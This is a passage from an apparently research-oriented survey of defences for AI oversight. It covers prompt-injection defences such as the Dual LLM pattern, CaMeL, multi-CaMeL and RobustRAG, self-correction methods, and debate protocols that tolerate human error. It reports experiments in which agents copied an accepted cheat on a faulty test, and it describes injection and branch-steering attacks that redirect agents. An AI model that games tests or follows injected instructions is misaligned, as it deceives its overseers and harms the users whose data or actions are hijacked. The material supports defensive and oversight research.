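Honest agents could slow the spread by posting warnings about the faulty test. In the networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them. Warnings were much less effective once the system had approved a cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabeled in the record, and 82% if it was labeled as accepted. A tree that relies on warnings from corrigible workers would therefore need to deliver them before a parent accepts the bad answer.

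These rates can't be used directly as *h*, because copying a convenient shortcut is much less serious than turning against the person one serves, and every task in these experiments was a programming problem with a single bad test. But the rates are far above the one-in-ten threshold for a tree with ten subquestions per worker, even though nobody designed the cheats to persuade their readers.

One result is more encouraging for HCH trees, in which every worker starts afresh. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were then given a new problem and an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' written notes, 39% cheated. Little of the habit passed through the notes, although no one had tried to write notes that would spread it.

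## Language-model systems that keep untrusted text away from the deciding worker

Language-model agents that read email or web pages now face the problem Christiano designed meta-execution to address, because what they read may contain a prompt injection. The user's request and the attacker's text reach the model as one stream of words, and no known method makes the model reliably obey only the request. Many defences train the model to be careful or mark the untrusted text, but *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to them.

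Two other kinds of defence change what each model reads. In the first, the model that decides what to do works with references to untrusted text but never sees the text itself. In the second, each copy of a model reads one document, and a fixed procedure combines the copies' answers. Neither defence makes the individual models harder to mislead, so both are partial tests of security amplification.

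### A planner that never reads the text

The software developer Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant into three parts. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, for example to send email. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, passes work between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, they proceed as follows:

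1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the quarantined model the actual text and stores the reply as VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user, and the controller fills in the summary.

The privileged model sees only the names, which work like the pointers in meta-execution, except that the model is never allowed to read what they point to. The quarantined model reads the whole email, which Christiano would have split among many workers. Willison expects that the quarantined model could be hijacked at any moment. His design limits what it can do once hijacked, but doesn't make it harder to hijack.

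The planner therefore only has to be benign on text from trusted sources, a much weaker assumption than being benign on every input. But someone must know which sources to trust. This is easy when the user types a request and the email comes from outside. It is harder for an HCH tree, where the question itself may contain the attack. The dual-model design has the same weakness if a user pastes hostile text into the request.

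### CaMeL's plans and labels

Hostile text can still cause harm even if the planner never reads it. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner may choose the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. If hostile text in the notes makes that model return a false address, the document goes to the wrong person.

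Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in 2025 and built CaMeL to address it. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a complete plan as a short program before any model reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example plan that reads the messages in a channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address from them, and sends a message to that address.

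An interpreter then runs the plan. It labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, and any value computed from others inherits their labels. Bob's address is untrusted because it came from untrusted messages. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a policy that allows email to known addresses and asks the user about any others.

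Hostile text can change the value of a variable in the plan but can't add a step, a guarantee called control-flow integrity. The labels and policies are a separate protection that limits the damage from false values.

A written plan also lets a program check it for mistakes before the agent acts. Nikolaou and colleagues built a checker that examines every path through a plan. If the rules require approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network, the checker rejects any plan that could skip approval and shows the planner where the problem is. The checker treats loops conservatively, so it may also reject some safe plans.

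### Tasks completed and costs

Researchers often test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in settings such as email and banking. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed a comparable number of tasks.

FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole plan in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) report in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that, with suitable policies, it stopped every attack in the benchmark. Without policy checks, some practical attacks succeeded against every planner tested, including FIDES. With policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. Hiding untrusted text helps when policies are on because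 a planner that has read such text loses permission to take many actions. With policies off, FIDES did 6.3% worse than the basic planner.

CaMeL lowered success rates more on harder tasks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it on AssetOpsBench, where one agent delegates industrial maintenance questions to four others. The success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. It could only follow paths it had already written and couldn't add a step in response to a result, as an ordinary agent can.

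Users also have to write and maintain the policies, and approve actions that the policies don't settle. Willison warns that people who are asked for approval too often start agreeing to everything, so it makes sense to judge these defences partly by how much an agent can do without asking. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes measuring autonomy as well as the number of tasks completed.

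### Trees of protected agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested whether a tree of agents, similar to an HCH tree, is secure if each agent runs CaMeL. In their example, a coordinating agent asks a database agent for information about job applicants, summarises it, and asks a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. Hostile text in the database did not change the first two agents' plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treats the coordinator as its user, so the hostile text arrived as a trusted instruction and changed that agent's plan.

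Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, no tree of two or more such agents has control-flow integrity if any of its tools returns untrusted text.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, divides every request into two parts. The child's planner reads the first part, a message that must not depend on the output of any tool. The second part is a set of named values that the planner can use in its plan but cannot read. The interpreter enforces the separation and keeps the labels on values that pass between agents. A request in this form is very close to a meta-execution message with pointers.

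The researchers rebuilt AgentDojo for groups of agents and made 949 attempts to attack each model in each configuration:

| Model | Attacks that succeed with no defence | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
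| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because no successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack without any defence, so stronger attacks might have produced different results. The main argument for multi-CaMeL is that untrusted text has no route to a planner. But this depends on correct labels, and CaMeL's interpreter can treat a value as trusted even when an untrusted condition determined it.

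On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered success by a further 3.2 points on average compared with CaMeL in each agent, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. The drop could be much larger in an HCH tree, where workers often need to read one reply before they know what to ask next. Under multi-CaMeL, a worker could attach the first reply to its next question, but could not word the question based on what the reply said.

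### When the plan depends on the text

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of actions solves it whatever the data are. Summarising the latest email is an example. Completing the tasks due today in a to-do list is data-dependent, because the list determines what the agent must do.

The planner needs information from the list to do the second task, but reading the list would remove its protection. A compromise is to let the quarantined model answer a question about the list in a fixed format, such as a choice among five categories. FIDES enforces such formats mechanically. Like yes-or-no replies in a tree, a fixed format stops a corrupted reader from passing on instructions, but the reader can still give a false answer.

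Another option is to write a plan that covers every likely situation. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, did this for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their plans for computer use had 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about five tool calls in an average plan for AgentDojo. Roughly half of each computer-use plan was fallbacks that never ran.

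The researchers report that their system kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. The corresponding figure for a single attempt was 28%. The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planner again at every step with the full history.

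The extra branches also give an attacker more ways to misdirect the agent. If the reader misreports the screen, the agent may follow a branch the planner wrote for a different situation. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried to prevent it by checking the reader's report against the web page's underlying code and by asking a second model, but attacks still got through both checks.

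*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) measured how much a fixed plan helps against this kind of attack. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against ordinary agents and 89.5% against dual-model systems, so control-flow integrity alone gave almost no protection. The paper proposes restricting in advance what each branch may do, for example which websites it may visit.

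*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. It describes general-purpose agents as unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on current language models.

Dongol gave a computer-checked proof of a version of this principle. An agent counts as secure if an injection never reveals more about the user's data than the same plan would reveal when run by a model that ignores injections. Any plan is secure in this sense if the system permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single action and that the model's tendency to obey injections does not depend on the user's secrets.

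The definition covers only leaks, so an injection could still cause harm without leaking anything. A system that refuses every action would also satisfy the definition. An assistant that has to reply to an email after reading it could not do so if replying were one of the withdrawn tools. Workers in an HCH tree have a similar difficulty, because they have to answer after reading and an answer alone can do harm.

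### Reading each document in isolation

The second design tolerates some false answers but limits their effect on the final answer. It applies to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents relevant to a question and a language model uses them to answer it. Normally the model reads all the documents together, so a single hostile one can determine the answer.

RobustRAG (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*) gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which answers the question from that document alone or replies that it doesn't know. For a multiple-choice question, a program then counts the copies' answers as votes. A hostile document may completely control the copy that reads it, but that copy has only one vote.

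Suppose the question is whether a tram line opened in 2019, 2020 or 2021, and a search returns ten documents, two of them hostile. Most of the honest documents that give a date support 2019, and the rest support 2020. The attacker's best strategy is to cast both hostile votes for 2020:

| Honest votes for 2019 | Honest votes for 2020 | Honest documents with no answer | Worst final result | Is 2019 certain to win? |
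|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 to 3 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 to 2 | yes |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 to 4 | no |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 to 5 | no |

The leading answer is safe if its lead among the honest votes is greater than the number of hostile documents. This holds whatever those documents contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. Unlike the earlier voting calculations, this guarantee doesn't require failures to be independent.

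It requires a limit on the number of hostile documents, but the system cannot check that the limit holds. If one page in ten were hostile and the search picked pages at random, 7% of searches would return three or more hostile documents out of ten. An attacker who can influence search rankings would raise that percentage. The vote also does not protect against mistakes shared by most of the honest documents or most copies of the model.

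Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten documents on 100 multiple-choice questions. With no attack, Llama 2, a small model from Meta, scored 79% with ordinary retrieval and 78% with RobustRAG. When one of the ten documents was hostile, the researchers could prove that RobustRAG would answer 69% of the questions correctly whatever that document contained. In a separate test on short-answer questions, with five of the ten documents hostile, they could not prove any such guarantee.

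One of RobustRAG's methods handles free-form answers, which seldom match exactly, by extracting keywords from each answer and keeping those that appear in enough answers. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords without seeing the documents. With ten answers, the default settings keep any keyword that appears in at least two, so two hostile documents could get a false keyword through. Guarding against two hostile documents requires a higher threshold, which will also remove more true keywords.

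The guarantees were weaker for short free-form answers, covering between 26% and 38% of questions. Accuracy under actual attacks was higher. In one set of tests with Mistral, another small model, the keyword method was right 72% of the time under each of two kinds of attack, compared with the guaranteed 38%. Ordinary retrieval was right 5% of the time under one attack and 16% under the other. The system took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval, rather than ten times as long, because each copy read much less text.

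Reading documents in isolation makes it hard to answer questions that depend on several of them. RobustRAG can instead read documents in small groups, but then one hostile document affects its whole group's answer. With groups of three, one of the methods recovered a seven-point loss in ordinary accuracy but could guarantee fewer answers.

Two later systems are attempts at a better compromise. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) checks which documents contradict each other and picks the largest set without contradictions, breaking ties in favor of the highest-ranked documents. The model then reads that set together, so it can combine information again, but it is also exposed to any hostile document that contradicts nothing in the set.

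*PRA-RAG* (2026) draws overlapping subsets of the documents and combines the model's results from each. Its standard test uses subsets of three from eight documents, one of which is hostile. If the subsets are random, 37.5% of them contain the hostile document. With two hostile documents, 64% would contain at least one, so larger subsets make the method less able to withstand additional hostile documents.

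For questions that need several documents, Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting the question into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each. An older experiment at Anthropic gives some evidence that this kind of isolation helps. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, gave a model based on an early version of Claude 1,200 multiple-choice questions and added a remark from the user suggesting a wrong answer. They compared three ways of answering:

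| Method | Accuracy without the suggestion | Loss of accuracy with the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions answered in the same conversation | 85.6% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions answered separately | 81.8% | 9.2 points |

Splitting the question helped only when the model answered each subquestion without seeing the misleading remark. The model did worst when it answered the subquestions in the same conversation. In a second test, where the correct answer to every worked example was option A, the three methods did not clearly differ.

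Isolation did not completely remove the suggestion's effect. The model still processed the original question, including the remark, when it chose the subquestions and combined the replies, so it could write misleading subquestions or disregard accurate replies, as a corrupted root can in an HCH tree.

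## Asking different questions to avoid unknown bad ones

Re-decomposition means answering the same question again through a different set of subquestions, which may lead to the right answer when the first set did not. For example, to estimate what a tram line will cost to maintain, one group of workers could look at similar lines in other cities, while another adds up wages, spare parts and electricity. Unlike ordinary voting, re-decomposition can succeed even when most copies of a worker get the original question wrong, as long as most sets of subquestions avoid the bad inputs. There is a proof that it works for certain mathematical functions.

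### Programs that correct themselves

Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, showed how to get reliable answers from a program that is wrong on some unknown part of its inputs. For example, a program might be meant to multiply any number from 0 to 999 by 37 and keep the last three digits. For 123 the correct answer is 551, because 37 × 123 = 4,551. If the program is wrong on 5% of inputs, including 123, it will give a wrong answer for 123 however many times we run it.

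The function is linear, which means that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*) for any *x* and *r*. Therefore

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*),

a formula that *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) traces to the computer scientist Richard Lipton. All sums start again from 0 after 999. If *r* is 600, the program computes *f*(723) = 751 and *f*(600) = 200, and the difference is 551. The program never sees 123.

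If *r* is equally likely to be any of the thousand numbers, so is *x* + *r*, whatever *x* is. Each call then hits a bad input 5% of the time, so an attempt with two calls goes wrong at most 10% of the time. A new *r* for each attempt makes the attempts independent, and a vote among three of them is wrong at most

3(0.1)² − 2(0.1)³ = 2.8%

of the time. With nine attempts, the figure falls below 0.1%.

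This method doesn't need any particular input to be safe. An adversary may choose *x*, and may even have chosen which 5% of inputs are bad, but can't choose *r*. As with random wording in meta-execution, the random choice turns a systematic error into a random failure, which voting can repair. The method assumes only that bad inputs are rare overall and that the two calls stay separate, since a program given both *x* + *r* and *r* could compute *x* and deliberately return a wrong answer.

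Each attempt must also be right more often than wrong, so the method needs a program that is wrong on less than a quarter of its inputs. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) gives the example of a program that is wrong on a fifth of its inputs. Each attempt is then wrong up to 40% of the time, and it takes about 130 attempts to bring the vote's error rate below 1%.

The same idea can show whether errors are rare enough, without a list of correct answers. A self-tester picks two random numbers and checks that the program's answers for them add up to its answer for their sum. A program that always returns 0 passes this test, so the tester also checks that adding 1 to a random input adds 37 to the answer. For multiplication with remainders, Warmbrand gives a tester that passes programs that are wrong on at most one input in 864 and fails programs that are wrong on at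 least one in 16. It needs about 7,100 rounds to be 99% reliable.

### Which functions allow it

Self-correction works for remainders and for multiplying integers, matrices and polynomials. To multiply two numbers, for example, the corrector randomly splits each into two parts and combines the four products of the parts. If the program errs on at most one input in 16, all four products are right at least three quarters of the time.

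Polynomials allow it too. The corrector picks a random straight line through the input *x*. Along this line, a polynomial of degree *d* depends on a single variable, and its values at any *d* + 1 points determine all the others. The corrector asks the program for the values at *d* + 1 points other than *x* and uses them to calculate the value at *x*. Each of these points is completely random on its own. A higher degree requires more points, so the program has to be more accurate. At degree 9, the corrector needs 10 points, so if the program is wrong on 1% of inputs, each attempt is wrong up to 10% of the time.

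All these functions are random-self-reducible, which means that anyone can quickly compute the value at any input from the values at random inputs. Feigenbaum and Fortnow's definition, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, requires each random query to have the same distribution for every input of a given length. This requirement is a much stricter version of Christiano's, which is that a subquestion leave out some information about its parent.

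Feigenbaum and Fortnow also proved that NP-complete problems probably have no random self-reduction that chooses all its queries at once. These are the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs, such as whether a timetable without clashes exists. If any of them did have such a reduction, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of ever larger problem classes built on NP, would collapse to its third level. Most complexity theorists do not expect this.

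That result doesn't cover reductions that choose later queries based on earlier answers, unless they use very few rounds. The difference could matter, because Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues proved in *The Power of Adaptiveness and Additional Queries in Random-Self-Reductions* that some problems have such a reduction but none that asks all its queries at once.

Whether a problem is random-self-reducible depends on whether the answers to different questions fit together in a regular pattern, not on how hard the problem is. The hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory are random-self-reducible, even though researchers believe they are harder than NP-complete problems.

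### Why everyday questions have no such recipe

Adding *r* to *x* works because the sum hides *x*, but combining two questions in words does not hide either one. Suppose workers always misjudge how much one port spends on trams. To imitate the formula, they could estimate how much the port and a randomly chosen city spend on trams together, then subtract the other city's spending. The combined question still mentions the port, so it will probably trigger the same misjudgement.

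Mathematicians can get around this for any yes-or-no function by replacing the function with a polynomial that gives the same answers when every input bit is 0 or 1. They then evaluate the polynomial at random points, where a bit might equal 17. If the question is whether a transit design is good, nobody can answer these random queries, because a person can't judge a design when one bit of its description is 17.

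Workers can always reword a question, but this gives much weaker protection. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains why for backdoors, which are errors that a malicious developer plants in a model. In one example, a model that screens tax returns approves a fraudulent one if the taxpayer writes the address in a certain way. A common defence, randomized smoothing, runs a model on many inputs close to the original and combines the results. A developer can defeat this by planting errors at every point near the chosen input, which hardly affects the model's average accuracy.

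Goldwasser and colleagues instead query the model at related points that each look like a random draw from the whole population. Few such points are bad, so the method removes the backdoor without finding it. But it works only if the correct answers are close to a function with a suitable structure, such as linear or polynomial.

Rewording a question changes it only slightly. Adding up wages and spare parts changes it more, but nobody can prove that the change is enough to avoid the bad questions. Suppose workers get 1% of subquestions wrong, each route uses ten subquestions, and a single wrong answer spoils a route. Then 9.6% of routes fail, and a majority vote among three independent routes fails about 2.6% of the time. More routes reduce this further, but only if they share no subquestions. If every route needs the same wage forecast, and workers have a 1% chance of getting it wrong, the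 failure rate stays at 1% or higher however many routes are used.

### A person who is wrong in unknown places

As self-correction shows, a designer would like to assume that people are wrong about few questions, without having to say which. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), builds a model on this assumption in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). The model is for a method called debate, in which two AI systems narrow their disagreement until it rests on a question small enough for a person to judge, as the debaters do in Christiano's game with the hidden image. The person does not have to check everything else, because an honest debater should be able to steer the disagreement towards a point on which the other side is wrong.

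The model starts with a large computation *M* that consults a human *H*, typically at the leaves of a tree. *M*(*H*) is the answer that *M* would give if someone ran it in full, as with an HCH tree. A full run would take too many steps, so debate is a way of getting the same answer while skipping most of them. If *M*(*H*) is unsafe, a debate that reproduces it will give an unsafe answer too.

*M* can average out random errors by asking often enough. To deal with a systematic error, it has to reach the answer through other questions, which amounts to re-decomposition. Few designs would do this by themselves. Irving therefore imagines that designers have a computation that is safe as long as *H* makes only random errors, and that they want to make it safe under a weaker assumption:

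if *x* is drawn from µ, the probability that *H* is wrong about *x* is at most ε.

Here µ is some distribution of questions, and nobody knows where the errors are. Designers can handle errors in known places by other means.

### Letting the critic overwrite answers

In Irving's protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob first picks a set of questions on which to distrust *H*. The set may contain at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from µ. Whenever the computation puts one of these questions to *H*, Bob may replace the answer with any other.

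If *H*'s errors would let Alice win with a false statement, Bob can replace all of *H*'s wrong answers with right ones, because by assumption there are few enough of them. But Bob may also replace right answers with wrong ones, so Alice can win only with an argument that would survive wrong answers to any fraction ε of the questions. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited abilities, Alice wins exactly when such an argument exists.

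An example in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) helps show which arguments survive. Suppose a claim about statistics is true if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. If 66 do, Bob has to change 17 answers to reverse the result. If only 50 do, one change is enough. One change also defeats any argument that needs every step to be true, as proofs usually do. If µ consists of 1,000 equally likely questions, including these 99, and ε is 1%, Bob may overwrite ten answers, which is enough to defeat every argument here except the one with 66 papers.

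Real debaters have limited abilities, so Bob can only use sets that are simple enough to find and describe. He might miss errors that have no pattern. Irving suspected that something useful would still hold in this case, but was not confident.

### A saved copy of the critic

Bob also can't write out the whole set, because there are far too many possible questions. Irving's solution is to save a snapshot of Bob's state and use it to decide which questions belong to the set. He calls this snapshot Cliff. The protocol has four steps:

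1. Alice and Bob receive the statement, and the system saves Bob's state as Cliff.
2. To check whether a question is in the set, the system asks Cliff and then restores the saved state.
3. The system draws questions from µ to make sure that Cliff does not reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob hold the debate, and Bob may overwrite *H*'s answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

Restoring the state means Cliff's verdict on one question can't depend on any other. Without this, Bob could accept nearly everything during the check and then reject whichever answer was about to decide the debate. The check takes little work, because 10,000 questions are enough to distinguish a snapshot that rejects 1% from one that rejects 2%. The first will reject about 100, give or take 20, and the second about 200.

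This is difficult because Bob must have thought through the whole strategy before the snapshot, when nobody knows where the debate will lead. Irving considered building up the set during the debate instead, but did not know how. Different branches of the argument can lead to the same question, so Bob's allowance cannot simply be divided among the branches.

### The questions a system produces

The choice of distribution for µ is crucial. Irving distinguishes a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally answer, from the induced distribution, meaning the questions that reach people once the debaters have learned to play well. The two may be very different. For example, people could answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly, while the debaters learn to ask strange questions that almost all fall in the remaining 1%.

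If no question is more than *K* times as likely in the debate as under µ, people are wrong about at most a fraction *K*ε of the questions they receive. With ε at 1%, a *K* of 10 allows errors on 10% of questions, and a *K* of 100 allows errors on all of them. In self-correction, *K* is always 1 because each query is a uniformly random input. In a debate or an HCH tree, the participants choose the questions, and at least one of them may benefit from a human error. Christiano's µ partly accounts for this by including subquestions as well as questions that people pick directly.

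Training for approval tends to select for whatever fools people, even if no participant intends it. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect the mistakes that remain in research by AI agents to be mostly those that reviewers miss.

Designers can at least observe the induced distribution by recording what trained debaters ask, whereas they may not know the natural one. But they would still have to assume that people are right about most of these questions. If they changed the protocol and retrained the debaters, the questions would probably change too.

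### Counting errors among the answers used

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) do without µ by counting errors among the answers a computation actually receives. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same when an adversary changes up to a fraction ε of those answers. They argue that this requirement is natural because a result that depends on every human judgement being right would not mean much.

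For such computations, a single AI system without an opponent can prove its result to a person. The AI commits to a full list of answers and shows that they lead to its result. If the result is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the answers must differ from what *H* would say, so the person can check the result by asking *H* a random sample of the questions. If ε is 1% and the result is wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including a false answer.

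In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) enforce the commitment in almost the same way as Irving's snapshot. They save the AI's state once it has worked out its answers, and return to that state before each question. The AI doesn't know what else the checker has asked, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another unless it can store notes somewhere the checker doesn't reset. In their experiment, a small image classifier served as *H*. The checker typically consulted it about 76 times, whereas running the largest computation in full would have taken 67 million consultations.

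These methods catch an AI that misreports what *H* would say, but not *H*'s own errors, which also count toward the error rate the computation can tolerate. If *H* is wrong about 0.5% of the questions and the computation tolerates 1%, the sample has to be twice as large, so that it can detect false answers at a rate of 0.5%. If *H* is wrong about 2%, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Arguments that rest on a few answers

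In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked what kinds of questions have arguments that survive an ε-fraction of errors, and gave a discouraging example in which *H* is replaced with an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. The debate is about whether one particular program *T* stops, and µ gives all programs equal weight. Only a tiny fraction of programs have anything to do with *T*, so Bob can overwrite every relevant answer. Alice has little hope of winning unless she can prove, without the oracle, whether *T* stops.

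The same thing happens whenever all the questions that bear on a statement make up less than a fraction ε of µ. For example, whether a tram tunnel will flood may depend on a few dozen questions about local geology. If µ covers everything that people ask one another, Bob can overwrite them all even when ε is one in a million. The rule is pessimistic, because people's real errors aren't chosen to suit the topic of the debate. But a designer who doesn't know where the errors are can't rule out that they include all the geology questions.

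A narrower µ would help Alice. If µ contained only questions about tunnels, the relevant ones would make up a much larger share, and Bob could overwrite few of them. But the assumption about *H* would be harder to believe, because someone who is wrong about 1% of all questions may well be wrong about 30% of those on tunnels.

Li and colleagues have since worked out how much work it takes to check an argument that rests on a few answers. In their protocol, Alice splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob either shows that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, in which case she loses, or picks one at random for the next round. Suppose she falsely states that 66 of the 99 papers support her claim. At least 17 of the 66 must then be false, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false one, even though he doesn't know which they are. If she says that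 50 papers support it, only one of them may be false, and Bob's chance of picking it would be one in 50.

These chances multiply from level to level. After four levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 256 chance of reaching a false subclaim in the first case, but perhaps only a 1 in 6.25 million chance in the second. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better if its only information about human judgement comes from asking questions. Arguments with a few decisive steps therefore take a lot of work to check, even when people make no mistakes.

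Depth also makes an argument more vulnerable to badly placed errors. Suppose a four-level tree takes a majority of 99 answers at every step, with 66 in favour each time. To reverse the final result, an adversary must reverse 17 answers at the top, 17 below each of those, and so on, which requires corrupting 17⁴ = 83,521 of the 96 million leaves, or 0.09%. In a single vote among 99 people with the same split, the adversary would have to reverse 17% of the answers.

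### Choosing ε

Wei Dai also doubted that anyone could measure ε, because nobody has correct answers to compare with for many of the questions that matter. The self-tester avoids this problem for linear functions by checking answers against one another, but answers to ordinary questions have no exact relation for it to test.

Irving replied with two suggestions. The first was to have teams of experts with plenty of time answer a sample of questions from µ. The difference between their answers and ordinary ones would give some idea of ε. This requires knowing µ, which he conceded is hard. It also misses errors that the experts share with everyone else, which may include many of the most important ones.

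He also suggested choosing ε by how much the system can tolerate. In a field such as AI safety research, designers could increase ε until the system stopped making progress, then reduce it a little. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing", although he expected to set several safety parameters this way. The method gives as much protection as possible while keeping the system useful, but it does not show that people's real error rate is below ε. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which AISI published before *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, treats how low systematic error must be as an open problem.

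A single number for ε may also be too simple. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. A debater who can tire or manipulate the judge can therefore increase ε during the debate. AI judges would not necessarily do better. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), AI judges that researchers had given a false belief became 1.7 to 12.6 percentage points less accurate after following a debate.

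### Evidence that fails together

Even if every answer is sound, a worker can make a mistake when combining them. Bowkis and colleagues at AISI describe ten research papers, each suggesting that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If the papers all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, they provide much less reassurance than ten independent results would.

Suppose the system has a 50% chance of being dangerous before anyone reads the papers. Each paper is certain to be reassuring if the system is safe, and has a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is dangerous. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance that the system is dangerous to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that a mistake in the shared theory would have made all ten reassuring regardless, the chance that the system is dangerous is still about 9%.

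Re-decomposition has the same problem. Two estimates of a tram line's maintenance costs may seem to confirm each other independently when both depend on the same wage forecast, and a worker who sees only the two totals can't tell. Comparing answers in pairs isn't always enough, because a group of results can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that no existing method, including debate and iterated amplification, can satisfactorily combine uncertain answers that are related like this. They propose testing how well AI agents predict sets of related events, and testing new methods on problems that experts can judge but the participants cannot. They also suggest that an agent could condense a large body of research into a few new results that predict the rest, so that people have fewer connections to work out. But this conflicts with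 Irving's rule, because Bob can easily overturn an argument that rests on a few results.

The protocols published later in 2026 avoid the problem instead of solving it. They assume a limit on the number of wrong answers but nothing about why the answers are wrong. If 17 of the 66 supporting papers are wrong, the majority is reversed whether they share one mistake or contain 17 separate ones. The guarantee therefore covers related errors as long as the total stays within the limit, but a single mistaken assumption behind 20 of the papers would push the total past it.

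To keep errors within the limit, Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave open how to turn this idea into a theory, which would have to predict how often someone who is wrong about one version of a question is also wrong about the others.
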